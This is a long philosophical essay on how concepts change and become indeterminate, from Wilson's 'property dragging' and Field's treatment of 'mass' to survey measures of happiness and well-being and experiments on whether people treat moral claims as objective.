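Features of things can influence how speakers use a word without the speakers knowing it. Brandom reports Wilson's examples of "property dragging", in which properties that people have at most vaguely noticed gradually change what they apply a predicate to and what they infer from it. For example, the yield stress of metals determined where engineers could rely on the Brinell test long before Tabor explained why.

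In the interview with Marshall, Wilson compares people in this position to explorers who think they have reached India when they are in the Bahamas. He uses the term "semantic mimic" for a method that seems to work because of one feature of the world but depends on another. Chemists once took dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of acids, as a mark of gold. The test seemed to detect gold itself, but platinum also dissolves in aqua regia, so the test was reliable only as long as nobody brought them platinum.

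This differs from open texture, although the two overlap. The islanders' word has open texture, because neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies to the bomber. But speakers faced with Waismann's gigantic cat would hesitate, because they have no rule for it. The islanders classify the bomber without hesitation, because they already have one rule that makes it a bird and another that excludes it, although they have no ranking of the two.

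### Why the outcome later seems inevitable

Years later, the islanders who call planes birds will remember always using the word for things that fly, and wrongly believing that all such things were alive. The islanders in the other history will remember always using it for certain animals, and wrongly believing that nothing else could fly. Each group now sees one of its old standards for applying the word as a false belief about birds. Both can support their verdict with real examples of past usage, and neither has any reason to notice that the same examples would have supported the opposite one. Jackman adds that circumstances can make one way of resolving the conflict so obvious that nobody considers another.

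English speakers look back on "gold" in the same way. If John Locke had pointed to some platinum in 1650 and called it gold, we would say he was wrong. Collins thinks that if chemists had discovered platinum by then, about a century earlier than they did, they might have called it gold because it passed the acid test. They might have kept doing so after learning that it was a different element, and we would then say Locke was right. This is uncertain, because platinum's colour counted against calling it gold. The Spanish miners who found it in South America named it *platina*, "little silver".

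The history of "jade" is better evidence because it actually happened. The Chinese word that English speakers translate as "jade" originally applied only to the mineral nephrite. In the eighteenth century the Chinese encountered jadeite and called it jade as well, and about a hundred years later mineralogists discovered that the two were different minerals. The Chinese also had a separate name for jadeite, *feicui*, so they had not simply confused the stones. Yet people still read older statements about jade as being about the same thing they call jade now.

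### Did the underlying kind settle it?

Kripke and Putnam's theory supports the islanders who refuse to call the bomber a bird. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that even then, "water" on Earth applied only to H₂O, because speakers used it for whatever was the same liquid as their own samples. Kripke gave a similar account of "gold".

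The theory explains how people can disagree across centuries. If "gold" had changed its extension with each new theory of metals, a chemist today who denied a 1700 chemist's claim about gold would be changing the subject. Collins borrows another example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. Suppose a law lets doctors take organs from consenting donors once they are dead, and everybody identifies death with loss of consciousness and a stopped heart and lungs. Doctors later learn to revive some people in this condition, such as a swimmer who has nearly drowned. Nobody would conclude that the law allows a surgeon to take the swimmer's organs. People would naturally say that their test for death had been faulty, and that the word had always applied to something the test detected only roughly.

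In these cases the samples share an underlying nature, and speakers already treat their tests as fallible signs of that nature. But machines can now keep a patient's heart beating after she has permanently lost consciousness, and Collins doubts that earlier usage and the biological facts are enough to settle whether such a patient is alive. Doctors can describe her condition completely and still disagree about whether "alive" applies to her.

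The theory implies that the islanders' word "bird" always applied only to animals of the same biological kind as terns and ibises. This assumes that they were using the word for a kind of animal. But terns and ibises are also samples of things that fly, and a language could have a word for those, as English has "flier". Collins points out that we could not learn which class the word stood for by studying the samples, however thoroughly. If the islanders had ever said that something flew but was not really a bird, that would have been evidence, but in the story they have had no occasion to say so.

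Even if speakers intend a word to name a natural kind, their samples may belong to several kinds at once. In Jackman's example, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for animals in Kenya and later named a different-looking type in Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They then found that the two interbreed and shade into each other near the Zambezi river. If the naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. "Grant's zebra has striped feet" would then have been false, since the zebras in Zimbabwe don't have them. Jackman's date for the name, around 1820, can't be right because the explorer James Grant was born in 1827, but the example still works as a thought experiment.

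Chemistry doesn't always settle what people call water. Segal discusses a customer who asks for water in a restaurant, gets a cup of tea, and says "That isn't water". At home, the same customer drinks tap water from a reservoir where somebody has put tea leaves as a purifier. This tap water is chemically indistinguishable from the tea. A defender of Putnam could plausibly answer that people speak loosely in restaurants, but would then be conceding that the everyday use of "water" depends on a liquid's purpose as well as its composition.

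In *Conceptual Change*, Gouvêa and Brigandt observe that scientific realism, not the history of actual concepts, motivated the philosophers who used Kripke and Putnam's theory to show that reference stays stable when theories change. This motivation helps explain why the theory fits "gold" much better than "jade", though it doesn't make the theory false. Thomas Kuhn took the opposite view, that words for natural kinds change their reference when theories change. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that their reference can change, but that Kuhn's supporters haven't conclusively established his thesis.

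### Field on "mass"

According to Collins, Wilson described his solution to the puzzle as a variation on one by Hartry Field. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field considered what physicists before Einstein meant by "mass". His answer, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that in some cases there is no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and we should say that it partially refers to both.

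Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newtonian physicists had no reason to separate. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, but at 60% of the speed of light the relativistic mass is 25% greater. The Newtonian use of "mass" only partly fits each quantity. Newtonians believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that its mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass.

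Field's rule is that a statement is true if it is true on every interpretation that the old usage partly supports, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. When a Newtonian said that the Sun has more mass than the Earth, his statement was true, because it holds for both quantities. When he said that mass doesn't depend on speed, his statement was neither true nor false. Oddly, the rule makes Newton's theory as a whole false, since neither quantity satisfies both of its claims about momentum and speed, even though neither claim is false by itself.

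Field's rule is a reasonable way to treat "mass", because relativity supplies exactly two candidates and the relation between them. The rule is harder to apply to a word like "bird", because the islanders may later meet balloons, drones and flightless birds, and each could divide the candidates again. Nobody can list all the interpretations that present usage partly supports, so the rule is mainly useful in hindsight.

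It also implies that the islanders' word became more definite when the bomber arrived, however they classified it. Collins objects that the islanders don't think they have changed anything, and that we should trust their judgment.

### Letting later use count

Collins and Jackman avoid this result by giving up step 2 of the argument. They defend temporal externalism, the view that what a word means at a given time can depend on how people use it afterwards. On this view, whether "bird" applied to planes all along depends on whether the islanders come to call planes birds. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Linguistic Practice* (2005) contrasts this view with "presentist" accounts, on which the meaning of "Grant's zebra" must have been indeterminate at first and changed later.

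The three accounts give different verdicts on what the islanders said before they met the bomber. The statements in this table are adapted from Jackman's examples:

| Earlier statement | Underlying kind | Partial denotation | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some birds are tasty" | true | true | true |
| "Birds live only on this island" | false | false | false |
| "All birds hatch from eggs" | true | neither | false if planes become birds, otherwise true |

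Jackman denies that temporal externalism lets the future cause the past. A battle counts as the final one of a war because no other battle follows it, but no later event causes the battle. On his account, the meaning of "bird" was unsettled before the bomber came, because it depended on which future became actual.

On Jackman's view, later use affects what a word meant earlier only if it settles a question that earlier use had left open. "Girl" once applied to children of both sexes, and he does not want to say that people who used it for boys were mistaken. If the islanders had died out before they saw a plane, or split into two groups that classified planes differently, the old meaning of their word would remain indeterminate, and he would accept Field's treatment.

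A drawback of Jackman's view is that the truth of what people said can depend on events that have nothing to do with them. An islander who died the day before the bomber came would have been right or wrong about eggs depending on where the bomber landed. The truth of Newton's statements about mass would depend on how textbook writers use the word. They once often used relativistic mass, and now mostly reserve "mass" for rest mass. Jackman concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his view to Field's. Field's seems better for judging what speakers were entitled to claim at the time, while Jackman's fits how people talk about the past.

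Both accounts count against semantic finality. On Field's account, the meaning of "bird" had not settled whether the word applied to planes. On Jackman's, it had, but only because of what the islanders did later, so nobody could have worked out the answer from how the word had been used until then.

### What "the same concept" can mean

If a concept stays the same only while its extension does, then the islanders acquired a new concept of a bird on Field's account and kept the old one on Jackman's. An unbroken chain of use is too weak a condition for keeping the same concept, because "girl" has one and its meaning has changed. Jackman proposes a condition between these two, that a practice of using a word stays the same if people settle the word's use in one of the ways their earlier use left open. In *Construction and continuity*, he connects this idea with the deliberate reform of concepts,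 which he thinks need not produce new ones.

His condition sorts "jade" and "girl" correctly, but it may hold at each step of a word's history without holding between the first use and the last. The islanders might extend "bird" from terns to planes, then to rockets, and then to satellites, as engineers sometimes do in slang. Their use of the word at each stage could allow the next extension, even though their original use for terns did not allow for satellites. Whether they still have the same concept would then depend on which two stages we compare.

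Gouvêa and Brigandt say that researchers can study how a concept behaves without deciding what makes it the same concept. This is sensible, because speakers usually need to know how much of what people used to say with a word is still reliable, rather than whether the concept is the same. Pacific navigators know that terns fly back to land at dusk. Suppose the islanders have a saying that a lost fisherman should follow the birds home in the evening. The saying is still good advice about terns, but if the islanders now call planes birds too, a fisherman who applies it to everything called a bird may follow a bomber out to sea.

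## Beyond physics: the case of happiness and well-being

Most of the words discussed so far belong to engineering or mechanics, and much of what we know about the structure of even "hard" comes from materials testing. Brandom thinks this raises the most serious methodological question about Wilson's work. Wilson presents his conclusions as lessons about concepts in general, but they might hold only for the unusual concepts he studied.

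### Three readings of Wilson

On the narrowest reading Brandom considers, Wilson has founded a new philosophy of engineering and applied mathematics. The structures he identified may come from using smooth mathematical functions to describe a world of atoms. If so, there is no reason to expect them in words unrelated to such functions.

On the broadest reading, every descriptive concept already has these structures, and the engineers' concepts seem special only because people have studied them so closely. For example, people have written whole books on measuring hardness but none on measuring untidiness.

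On Brandom's intermediate reading, any descriptive concept would develop these structures if people pushed it hard enough, by applying it to unusual cases, drawing more exact conclusions from it, or treating it as a quantity and building instruments to measure it. The intermediate and broad readings differ only over concepts that nobody has pushed yet. They are hard to tell apart because studying a concept closely usually involves pushing it.

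Brandom suggests looking at the law, where generations of judges and law professors have publicly extended and criticized concepts such as contract, property and strict tort liability (liability for harm even without carelessness). For example, rules that suit two merchants bargaining over a price do not transfer easily to a customer who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms, and a court has to decide which rules still apply. Brandom thinks Wilson's ideas would very likely illuminate such cases, and that this would be the best possible evidence that they apply beyond engineering. But he admits he has no expertise in these legal concepts, so this is a prediction rather than a case study. Law is also a peculiar test because a court can make something a contract by ruling that it is one, while the yield stress of steel doesn't depend on what a standards body decides.

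Happiness is a better test in this respect, and people have applied the concept widely. The annual World Happiness Report draws on a Gallup survey of more than 100,000 people a year in about 140 countries.

### Ladders, laughter and lists

Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and to say where they stand. Researchers call the answer a life evaluation. Gallup also asks about emotions, such as whether people laughed a lot the day before or felt worried for much of it. The country ranking that newspapers report every March uses only the ladder. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, explain that life evaluations are more stable than emotions and vary more between countries.

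A third approach, objective list theories, holds that certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make a person's life go better whether or not she enjoys them or thinks her life is going well. Many governments now track well-being with lists of indicators. A woman who is healthy, has close friends and rates her life at 7, but feels flat most days, would do well on such a list, fairly well on the ladder, and badly on the emotion questions.

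Whole countries can differ in the same way. This table compares life evaluations for 2023–2025 with answers about smiling and laughing from 2024, which appear in Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* (2025):

| Country | Life evaluation | Rank of 147 | Smiled or laughed a lot yesterday | Rank of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 6.63 | 33rd | 47% | 142nd |
| Panama | 6.55 | 39th | 90% | 4th |
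| Indonesia | 5.62 | 87th | 92% | 1st |
| Türkiye | 5.30 | 94th | 36% | 144th |
| Senegal | 4.79 | 107th | 91% | 2nd |

Kazakhstan and Panama have almost the same life evaluation, but the share of people who said they had laughed was nearly twice as large in Panama. This difference is much too large to be sampling error, which was at most about five percentage points for the emotion questions. About 12% of Kazakhs gave no yes-or-no answer about laughing, but even if all of them had laughed, Kazakhstan would still be far below Panama.

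Countries also rank differently on different emotion questions. Only 13% of Kazakhs reported a lot of worry, the lowest figure in the world. In Senegal, where almost everyone had laughed, 61% had been in physical pain, the third-highest figure. Anyone who wants to rank countries by emotion therefore has to decide how to weigh laughter against pain.

The measures can also show different trends. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, life evaluations rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell in 41, which suggests that more of the world became happier than less happy. But according to Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026), worry and sadness were each eight percentage points more common worldwide in 2025 than in 2006, while smiling and laughing had hardly changed.

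Helliwell and colleagues see no conflict between their ladder and the governments' lists. They say officials can use a list to find ways to improve lives, then use life evaluations to decide how much weight each item should get. This procedure is consistent, but the weights would be different if they were based on emotions. In Helliwell and colleagues' statistical model, doubling a country's income per person goes with a rise of about 0.21 on the ladder if nothing else changes. If ten more people in every hundred are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives, the ladder score is about 0.15 higher. Doubling income looks better on the ladder, but the extra freedom goes with a rise of about four percentage points in positive emotions, while the extra income goes with no detectable rise. These are correlations, so they don't show what a policy would achieve, but they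 show that the choice of measure can reverse a decision.

### Agreeing about the millionaire and the prisoner

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) suggests that the way children learn the word "happy" explains how people can use it for such different things and rarely notice. A girl sees a millionaire with a loving family and a beautiful house, and her father says that he must be very happy. Then she sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother says that he must be very sad. The millionaire has both more positive emotion than the prisoner and a better opinion of his life, so she can't tell from these examples which of the two "happy" refers to. Other children learn from similar examples and may settle on a slightly different mixture. Alexander calls the everyday concept "an unprincipled conflation" of several properties, since nobody decided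 how to weight them.

Two people with different mixtures will agree that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans, but they may disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans. When Alexander wrote, Scandinavians scored higher in surveys of life evaluation, and Latin Americans scored higher in surveys of positive emotion. Costa Rica has since risen to fourth place on the ladder, with 7.44 against Finland's 7.76, so Kazakhstan and Senegal would now be a better example.

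Alexander borrowed the statistics from Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, who asked why the tallest basketball players aren't the best ones, even though height helps. Suppose X and Y are two measures of happiness, each with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Then Y can be written as:

Y = 0.8X + 0.6Z

Here Z also has a standard normal distribution and is independent of X. The 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²), which keeps the standard deviation of Y at 1. Someone who is 4 deviations above average on X has an expected Y of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. She is probably very happy by either measure, but the chance that her Y is also 4 or more is only about 9%. (Lewis calls the multiplier R-squared, but it is the correlation itself. R-squared is 0.64 here, and would wrongly predict a Y of 2.56.)

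The person with the highest Y will usually be someone else. About 43 times as many people are at least 3 standard deviations above the mean on X as are at least 4 above it, and in a group that much larger, somebody is likely to have a very high Z.

The chance that X and Y rank two people differently depends only on how far apart they are on X, whether both are near the average or far above it. This differs slightly from Alexander's conclusion that people with different concepts agree on ordinary cases and disagree at the extremes. If two people are 3 standard deviations apart on X, the chance that Y reverses their order is about 1 in 430. If they are half a standard deviation apart, it is about 32%. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* made the same point by covering up parts of the graph. Looking at any narrow range of X weakens the correlation, whether the range is in the tail or in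 the middle.

The country data fit this better than they fit a rule about extremes. Sierra Leone is second from last on the ladder and has the least enjoyment and the most worry and pain of any country in Gallup's emotion survey. Denmark is third on the ladder and has the most enjoyment. The sharpest disagreements are about countries such as Indonesia and Senegal, which rank far from either end of the ladder. Extremes are still risky for anyone searching for the happiest possible case, because the best candidates will all score high on the measure she searched with and so differ little on it. Alexander goes on to apply the argument to moral theories.

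Some readers of Alexander's essay thought principal component analysis could recover a single concept. This technique finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. One of them replied that the technique can't determine whether positive emotion matters more to happiness than a person's judgment of her life. This is right, because if two measures are on the same scale and positively correlated, the technique always gives them equal weight, whatever they measure, even height and skill at basketball.

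### Is Masha doing well?

In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, the philosopher Alexandrova describes a dispute between two groups of psychologists. One group preferred to measure happiness by adding up how people felt from moment to moment, and the other by asking them how satisfied they were with their lives. The two methods can give different results for a colonoscopy. A few extra minutes of mild discomfort at the end add to the total pain, but a patient may remember the whole procedure as less painful because it ended gently. Alexandrova decided that the groups were studying two different phenomena rather than disagreeing about measurement. The question was then how each phenomenon was related to well-being, or how well a life is going for the person who lives it.

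She then came to doubt that "well-being" has a single meaning either. In her main example, which Fletcher (2019) quotes at length in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, three people ask a pregnant woman called Masha how she is doing. Masha has slipped on some ice, and a passer-by concludes that she is fine because she isn't badly hurt and can get home. A close friend concludes that she isn't doing well, because she is depressed and her hopes have come to nothing. A social worker concludes that she is doing well, because she has enough money and people to rely on. Masha's life is the same in all three conversations, but Alexandrova thinks that all three people are right, because "doing well" has a different meaning in each. The context affects both how much of a good Masha needs and which goods count.

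She finds the same variety in research. Development economists use "well-being" for a minimal quality of life, doctors for quality of life as far as health affects it, and psychiatrists for mental health. A general theory, such as the view that well-being consists of pleasure, doesn't help anyone decide whether a questionnaire for diabetes patients measures their well-being, because nobody has written principles that lead from the theory to the questionnaire. In Wilson's terms, these would be translation principles.

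Fletcher accepts half of this, agreeing that the level of well-being a person needs to count as doing well varies with context. A visitor can truthfully tell a friend recovering from a serious accident that she is doing really well, even if she is doing badly by everyday standards. But this is compatible with a single scale of well-being, just as the height that counts as tall varies with context even though there is a single scale of height.

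He denies that the goods that make up well-being also vary. He says that researchers in different fields study different things connected with well-being, including its causes, preconditions and signs, and loosely call them all "well-being" because the distinctions rarely matter to their work. As evidence, he imagines a philosopher pressing the social worker on whether Masha is really doing well. She would presumably say that money and company usually lead to a good life, not that they are all there is to one.

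Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, adds that the passer-by wants to know whether Masha needs an ambulance and isn't asking about her well-being. When she says she is okay, she releases him from any duty to help. This seems right, and it leaves Alexandrova with only the friend and the social worker as examples.

Fletcher's question to the social worker is useful because it shows how "well-being" differs from "hardness". A technician who has measured a steel blade at 60 on the Rockwell C scale can't check this against a further standard of how hard the blade really is. The social worker, however, defers to a standard beyond her checklist, which makes the checklist look like an imperfect measure of something else.

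But her deference shows only that she believes there is such a standard. People have believed the same about hardness, and Wilson's point about ghost properties is that a shared word encourages this belief even when it is false. The best candidate for the further standard is the friend's overall judgment. Suppose Masha's mood recovers while her hopes stay unfulfilled. One friend might say she is doing well and another that she isn't, although both know everything about her life. Fletcher would have to say either that one of them is wrong about well-being or that they are talking about different aspects of it. The first answer requires a correct way to weigh mood against hopes, and whether there is one is the point in dispute. The second explains the disagreement without showing that the aspects combine into one overall well-being.

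Hawkins also has a practical argument for a single concept of well-being. Social workers presumably adopted their checklist because poor and isolated mothers tended to do badly. She argues that critics of the checklist need a concept of how a life is going all things considered, or people may start to think that money and company are well-being. That danger is real, but avoiding it doesn't require a single standard. If a severely depressed woman is doing well by the checklist, her mood, her own judgment of her life and her friends' opinions all count against the checklist, however one weighs them.

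In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) responds to Alexandrova with a revised general theory based on the capability approach, which evaluates lives by what people are able to do and be. The same difficulty arises again when one person is more able to find work and another is more able to keep her friends.

### Imperfect measurement or a patchwork

A correlation between two measures can't show whether they measure the same thing. Suppose happiness is a single property, and two survey questions each measure it with some random error. If happiness accounts for 80% of the variation in the answers to each question, the answers will have a correlation of 0.8. But the answers could have the same correlation if each question perfectly measured a different property, and the arithmetic about X and Y would still apply.

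Other variables can help to separate these possibilities. If both questions measure one property and their errors are random, anything that affects the answers must do so by changing that property. Say that the ladder rises by p for each unit of happiness, and positive emotion rises by q. If more freedom makes people happier by b units, the ladder rises by pb and positive emotion by qb, so the ratio between the two effects is q/p. The ratio must be the same for income, friendship or anything else. Helliwell and colleagues report the figures needed to check this:

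| Factor | Effect on ladder | Effect on positive emotion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (logarithm) | 0.297 | −0.014 | −0.05 |
| Having someone to count on | 2.82 | 0.309 | 0.11 |
| Freedom | 1.546 | 0.386 | 0.25 |

The ratios are clearly different. If the ratio for income were 0.11, for example, its effect on positive emotion would be about 0.033, which is five standard errors above the estimate of −0.014. So the simplest version of the claim that both questions measure the same thing is false, at least for national averages. The relation between the two measures might differ among individuals within a country.

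A defender of a single concept can reply that the errors are systematic. Perhaps the image of a ladder makes people think about money, which makes rich countries' scores too high. Perhaps people in some countries laugh out of politeness, or think it frivolous to tell an interviewer that they laughed. Helliwell and colleagues suggest that cultural differences in how people think about and report their lives may partly explain why East Asian countries score slightly lower on the ladder than their model predicts.

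Researchers could test such explanations by replacing the ladder with a different image to see whether income matters less, or by recording how often people laugh. If corrections like these made the measures agree, that would be good evidence that they measure one property. Something similar happened with metals when Tabor showed that the Brinell and Vickers tests differ because they strain the sample by different amounts. If the measures still disagreed after every correction that both sides accepted, it would be more reasonable to conclude that they measure different properties.

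Even this would not make "happiness" a patchwork, because the word might refer to only one of the properties. Helliwell and colleagues treat positive emotion as one of several things that support a good life evaluation, and their figures are consistent with this. Among otherwise similar countries, ten percentage points more positive emotion goes with a score about 0.2 higher on the ladder. But something can improve people's lives, as sunshine may, without being part of what "happiness" refers to.

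We therefore also need evidence about how people use the word. Gallup doesn't interview anyone under 15, and a two-year-old couldn't place her life on a ladder. Her parents call her happy because she laughs a lot and seldom cries. A biographer who says that a politician had a happy life relies much more on the politician's own judgment of it. As a child grows up, questions about her life as a whole gradually become more suitable, much as scratch tests become more suitable for more brittle materials. At 14 we can use either mood or these questions, and the two methods may give different answers for a boy who is miserable most evenings but thinks his life is going very well.

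An experimenter could ask one group of people to judge several toddlers and another to judge several biographies, and then tell both groups everything about the boy. If the groups disagreed about him, and still disagreed after comparing their reasons, "happy" would show the path-dependence that Brandom describes for "hard". If they came to agree, this would suggest a single concept that each group had at first applied imperfectly. They might also say that the answer depends on whether "happy" refers to the boy's moods or his life, in which case the word would have an ambiguity that its speakers already understand. Helliwell and colleagues give some support to this last possibility, since they report that people answer quite differently when asked about their lives than when asked about their feelings.

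The result would also bear on Brandom's three readings. If people separated the two meanings, philosophers could describe "happy" without Wilson's ideas, and the narrow reading would survive this test. Path-dependence in people who had never seen a rating scale would favour the broad reading. Path-dependence that appeared only when the experimenter made people give exact scores would favour the intermediate one.

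## Moral words: one meaning or several

Brandom expected Wilson's ideas to apply to the law, and a criminal trial had already led the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin to a similar idea. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), Austin discusses an asylum attendant called Finney, who turned on the hot tap by mistake and scalded to death a patient he thought had left the bath. The judge told the jury that inadvertence without serious blame was what people properly call an accident. Austin objects that "inadvertence", "mistake" and "accident" are not interchangeable, and that the judge never made clear whether he was excusing Finney for turning on the tap, which Finney did by mistake, or for scalding the patient, which he did not do by mistake.

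Austin thought that people build their vocabulary for actions on simple models. He supposed that the model for "cause" was a person doing something simple, such as shoving a stone, and that people later extended the word to events that nobody brings about. We may be able to tell results, effects and consequences apart in simple cases, but in complicated ones the differences can blur until the words are no longer useful. He also warned that the models need not fit together into one scheme, since some may conflict or be "simply disparate". In a footnote, he applied this to "right" and "good". Philosophers assume that the true meanings of such words will fit together, but Austin wrote that "all historical probability is against it" in a language drawn from so many civilizations.

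His warning concerns how several words fit together, while the puzzle about hardness arises within a single word. "Right" and "good" could each stand for one property even if no theory combined them. But if one word has come to be used with several models, the same misfit could arise within that word.

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre made the much bolder historical claim that our moral language has lost most of the beliefs and practices that gave it sense. He imagines that mobs destroy the laboratories and burn the books, and that later generations try to piece science together from torn pages. They argue about relativity and use words like "neutrino", but without most of the beliefs and practices that gave those words their sense. In Aristotle's ethics, moral rules told people how to get from what they happened to be to what they would be if they fulfilled their purpose as human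 beings. Someone who knows what a watch is for can infer that a watch that keeps terrible time is a bad one, and Aristotelians could reason about people the same way. Early modern thinkers gave up the idea of a human purpose but kept many of the rules. On MacIntyre's account, arguments about war and abortion never end because each side reasons from a fragment of a different lost framework.

MacIntyre's fragments differ from Wilson's patches, because a patch works well within its limits and a fragment has lost what made it work. The claim that moral words are mostly fragments seems too strong. People agree that a neighbour was wrong to steal a bicycle, and they rely on one another's judgments about whom to trust, which is more than the imaginary scientists could do with "neutrino". More plausibly, "wrong" has inherited ways of judging from several traditions. But methods with different histories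 can track the same property, as the Brinell and Vickers tests largely do. A word's history can therefore only suggest where to look for patches.

### Gill and Loeb on ordinary moral talk

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. In the twentieth century its main disputes included whether moral judgments describe facts or express attitudes, whether moral reasons are absolute or relative, and whether anyone who judges an act wrong must be motivated to avoid it. Gill (2009), in *Indeterminacy and variability in meta-ethics*, points out that both sides in each dispute assumed that ordinary moral talk was uniform and determinate enough to prove one of them right. He doubts that it is that uniform or that determinate.

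Talk is indeterminate if nothing in it favours one theory over the other. For example, a mother who tells her son that hitting is wrong may never have wondered whether it would also be wrong for people with completely different standards, and nothing she says or does need commit her to an answer. Talk is variable if some of it fits one theory and some fits the other. In an example from Van Gorkum's *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* (2020), two people who say that torturing a baby for fun is wrong will think that anyone who denies it is mistaken, which fits absolutism better. But when people disagree about a controversial issue, they may think that neither of them is mistaken, which fits relativism better.

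According to De Mesel, in *Are Moral Judgments Semantically Uniform?*, Gill thinks philosophers could have missed this because they collected a few examples of moral talk and then looked for the analysis that best fit those examples. A few examples are enough if all moral talk works the same way. De Mesel tests this assumption of uniformity with the sentence "That woman needs help". A man in a wheelchair says it to get an indifferent companion to help the victim of an attack. A pregnant woman cries it out while watching a documentary about a criminal gang hunting a pregnant woman. A committee member says it after a long discussion of a patient's request for euthanasia. De Mesel hears a prescription in the first case, an emotion in the second and a belief in the third.

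These cases do not show that the sentence has three meanings, because "The door is open" can also be a request, a complaint or a report without changing its meaning. De Mesel claims only that philosophers must argue for uniformity rather than assume it, which is fair.

Gill allows for variation between speakers and between contexts, and the difference matters for Wilson's account. Suppose Anna always uses "wrong" for what breaks a universal moral law, and Ben always uses it for what his community forbids. Each uses the word uniformly, but they speak different dialects. With "hard", speakers agree on how the word applies to different materials. Even a steelmaker who never touches rubber accepts that a durometer is the right instrument for testing it. To find patches in "wrong", we would need people who apply the word by different methods in different settings and accept each method in its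 own setting.

The philosopher Don Loeb suspects that moral talk has more serious problems than Gill thinks. According to Sayre-McCord's *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry* (2014), Loeb thinks that at least some people's use of moral words commits them both to there being objective moral facts and to there being none. If so, he argues, moral words may not refer to anything. Sayre-McCord finds two versions of this idea. In one, "wrong" expresses an incoherent concept, as "round square" does, that nothing could satisfy. In the other, "wrong" expresses no concept at all.

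Neither conclusion follows if people keep the conflicting commitments apart. Someone who thinks there is a moral fact about torture but none about premarital sex contradicts herself only if each commitment is supposed to cover every moral question. The boundaries between tests keep "harder than" coherent in the same way. So the evidence Loeb expects to find would be compatible with a facade, in which "wrong" had a referent in each patch but no single referent across all of them.

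Sayre-McCord replies differently, saying that metaethicists want to understand people who are genuinely engaged in moral thought, not everybody who uses the word "wrong". Suppose, by analogy, that you wonder whether God exists, and then learn from a careful survey that most people now use "God exists" to mean that there is love and mystery in the world. You would need new words for your question, but the survey would not have answered it or shown that it was confused. He admits that the evidence might still support some version of Loeb's view.

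With this reply, philosophers can keep their question, but they can no longer claim to describe people in general. They must also be able to recognise genuine moral thought beforehand. Sayre-McCord says the rival schools agree well enough on the central cases. But if Gill is right, they may agree because they all assumed that moral talk is uniform when they chose their examples.

### Do people treat moral claims as objective?

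Psychologists have tried to find out what people without philosophical training think. A moral claim is objective, in the sense they mostly use, if its truth does not depend on the standards of any person or group. In the first experiment of Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, 50 Princeton undergraduates read 26 statements about ethics, social conventions, taste and plain facts. One of the ethical statements was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. The students rated how far they agreed with each statement and classed it as true, false or an opinion. Goodwin and Darley then picked five statements on which a student had a strong view, told the student that somebody else had disagreed, and asked what followed. They combined the two answers like this:

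| Student's view of the statement | Response to the disagreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | The other person is surely mistaken | Fully objective |
| True or false | Perhaps neither of us is mistaken | Intermediate |
| An opinion | The other person is surely mistaken | Intermediate |
| An opinion | Perhaps neither of us is mistaken | Least objective |

On average, the students treated ethical statements as almost as objective as scientific facts and clearly more objective than conventions or tastes. The scores varied considerably across ethical statements and across students. A second experiment with a better measure gave similar results.

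The first experiment provides little evidence about patches, because only two of each student's five statements were ethical. It produced 100 answers about moral disagreement, spread over several issues, with just one pair to compare for each student.

Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) review the much larger body of evidence collected since then in *Signaling (in)tolerance*. They report that people overwhelmingly treat some moral issues as relative and mostly treat others as objective, and that the same person often gives different answers for different issues. Recent studies tend to find more relativist than objectivist answers, the reverse of what philosophers had long assumed. The philosopher Thomas Pölzler reanalysed four early studies and argues that even those fit a mixed picture when properly interpreted.

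The answers also depend on things that seem unrelated to whether a claim is objective. People give more objectivist answers when they believe that most others agree with the claim, and experimenters can produce this effect by changing how much agreement participants think there is. They also give more objectivist answers after a competitive discussion than after a cooperative one.

One well-known result of this kind now looks doubtful. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found that people were more relativist about disagreements with a warrior tribe, or with aliens who cared only about making pentagons, than about disagreements within their own culture. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) suspected that participants thought the aliens didn't understand what the harmful act involved. When they changed the design to address this, most of the apparent relativism disappeared and they found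 high rates of objectivism. If they are right, people in the earlier study were excusing a misunderstanding, and their answers aren't evidence about what "wrong" means.

Moss and colleagues suggest that people use such answers to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. In their studies, participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, but also as less morally serious. When asked to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants changed their answers to suit that person. But in the last of the five studies, participants who only expected such a person to evaluate them answered no differently from the others. So the social rewards seem real, but Moss and colleagues have not shown that these rewards explain people's answers.

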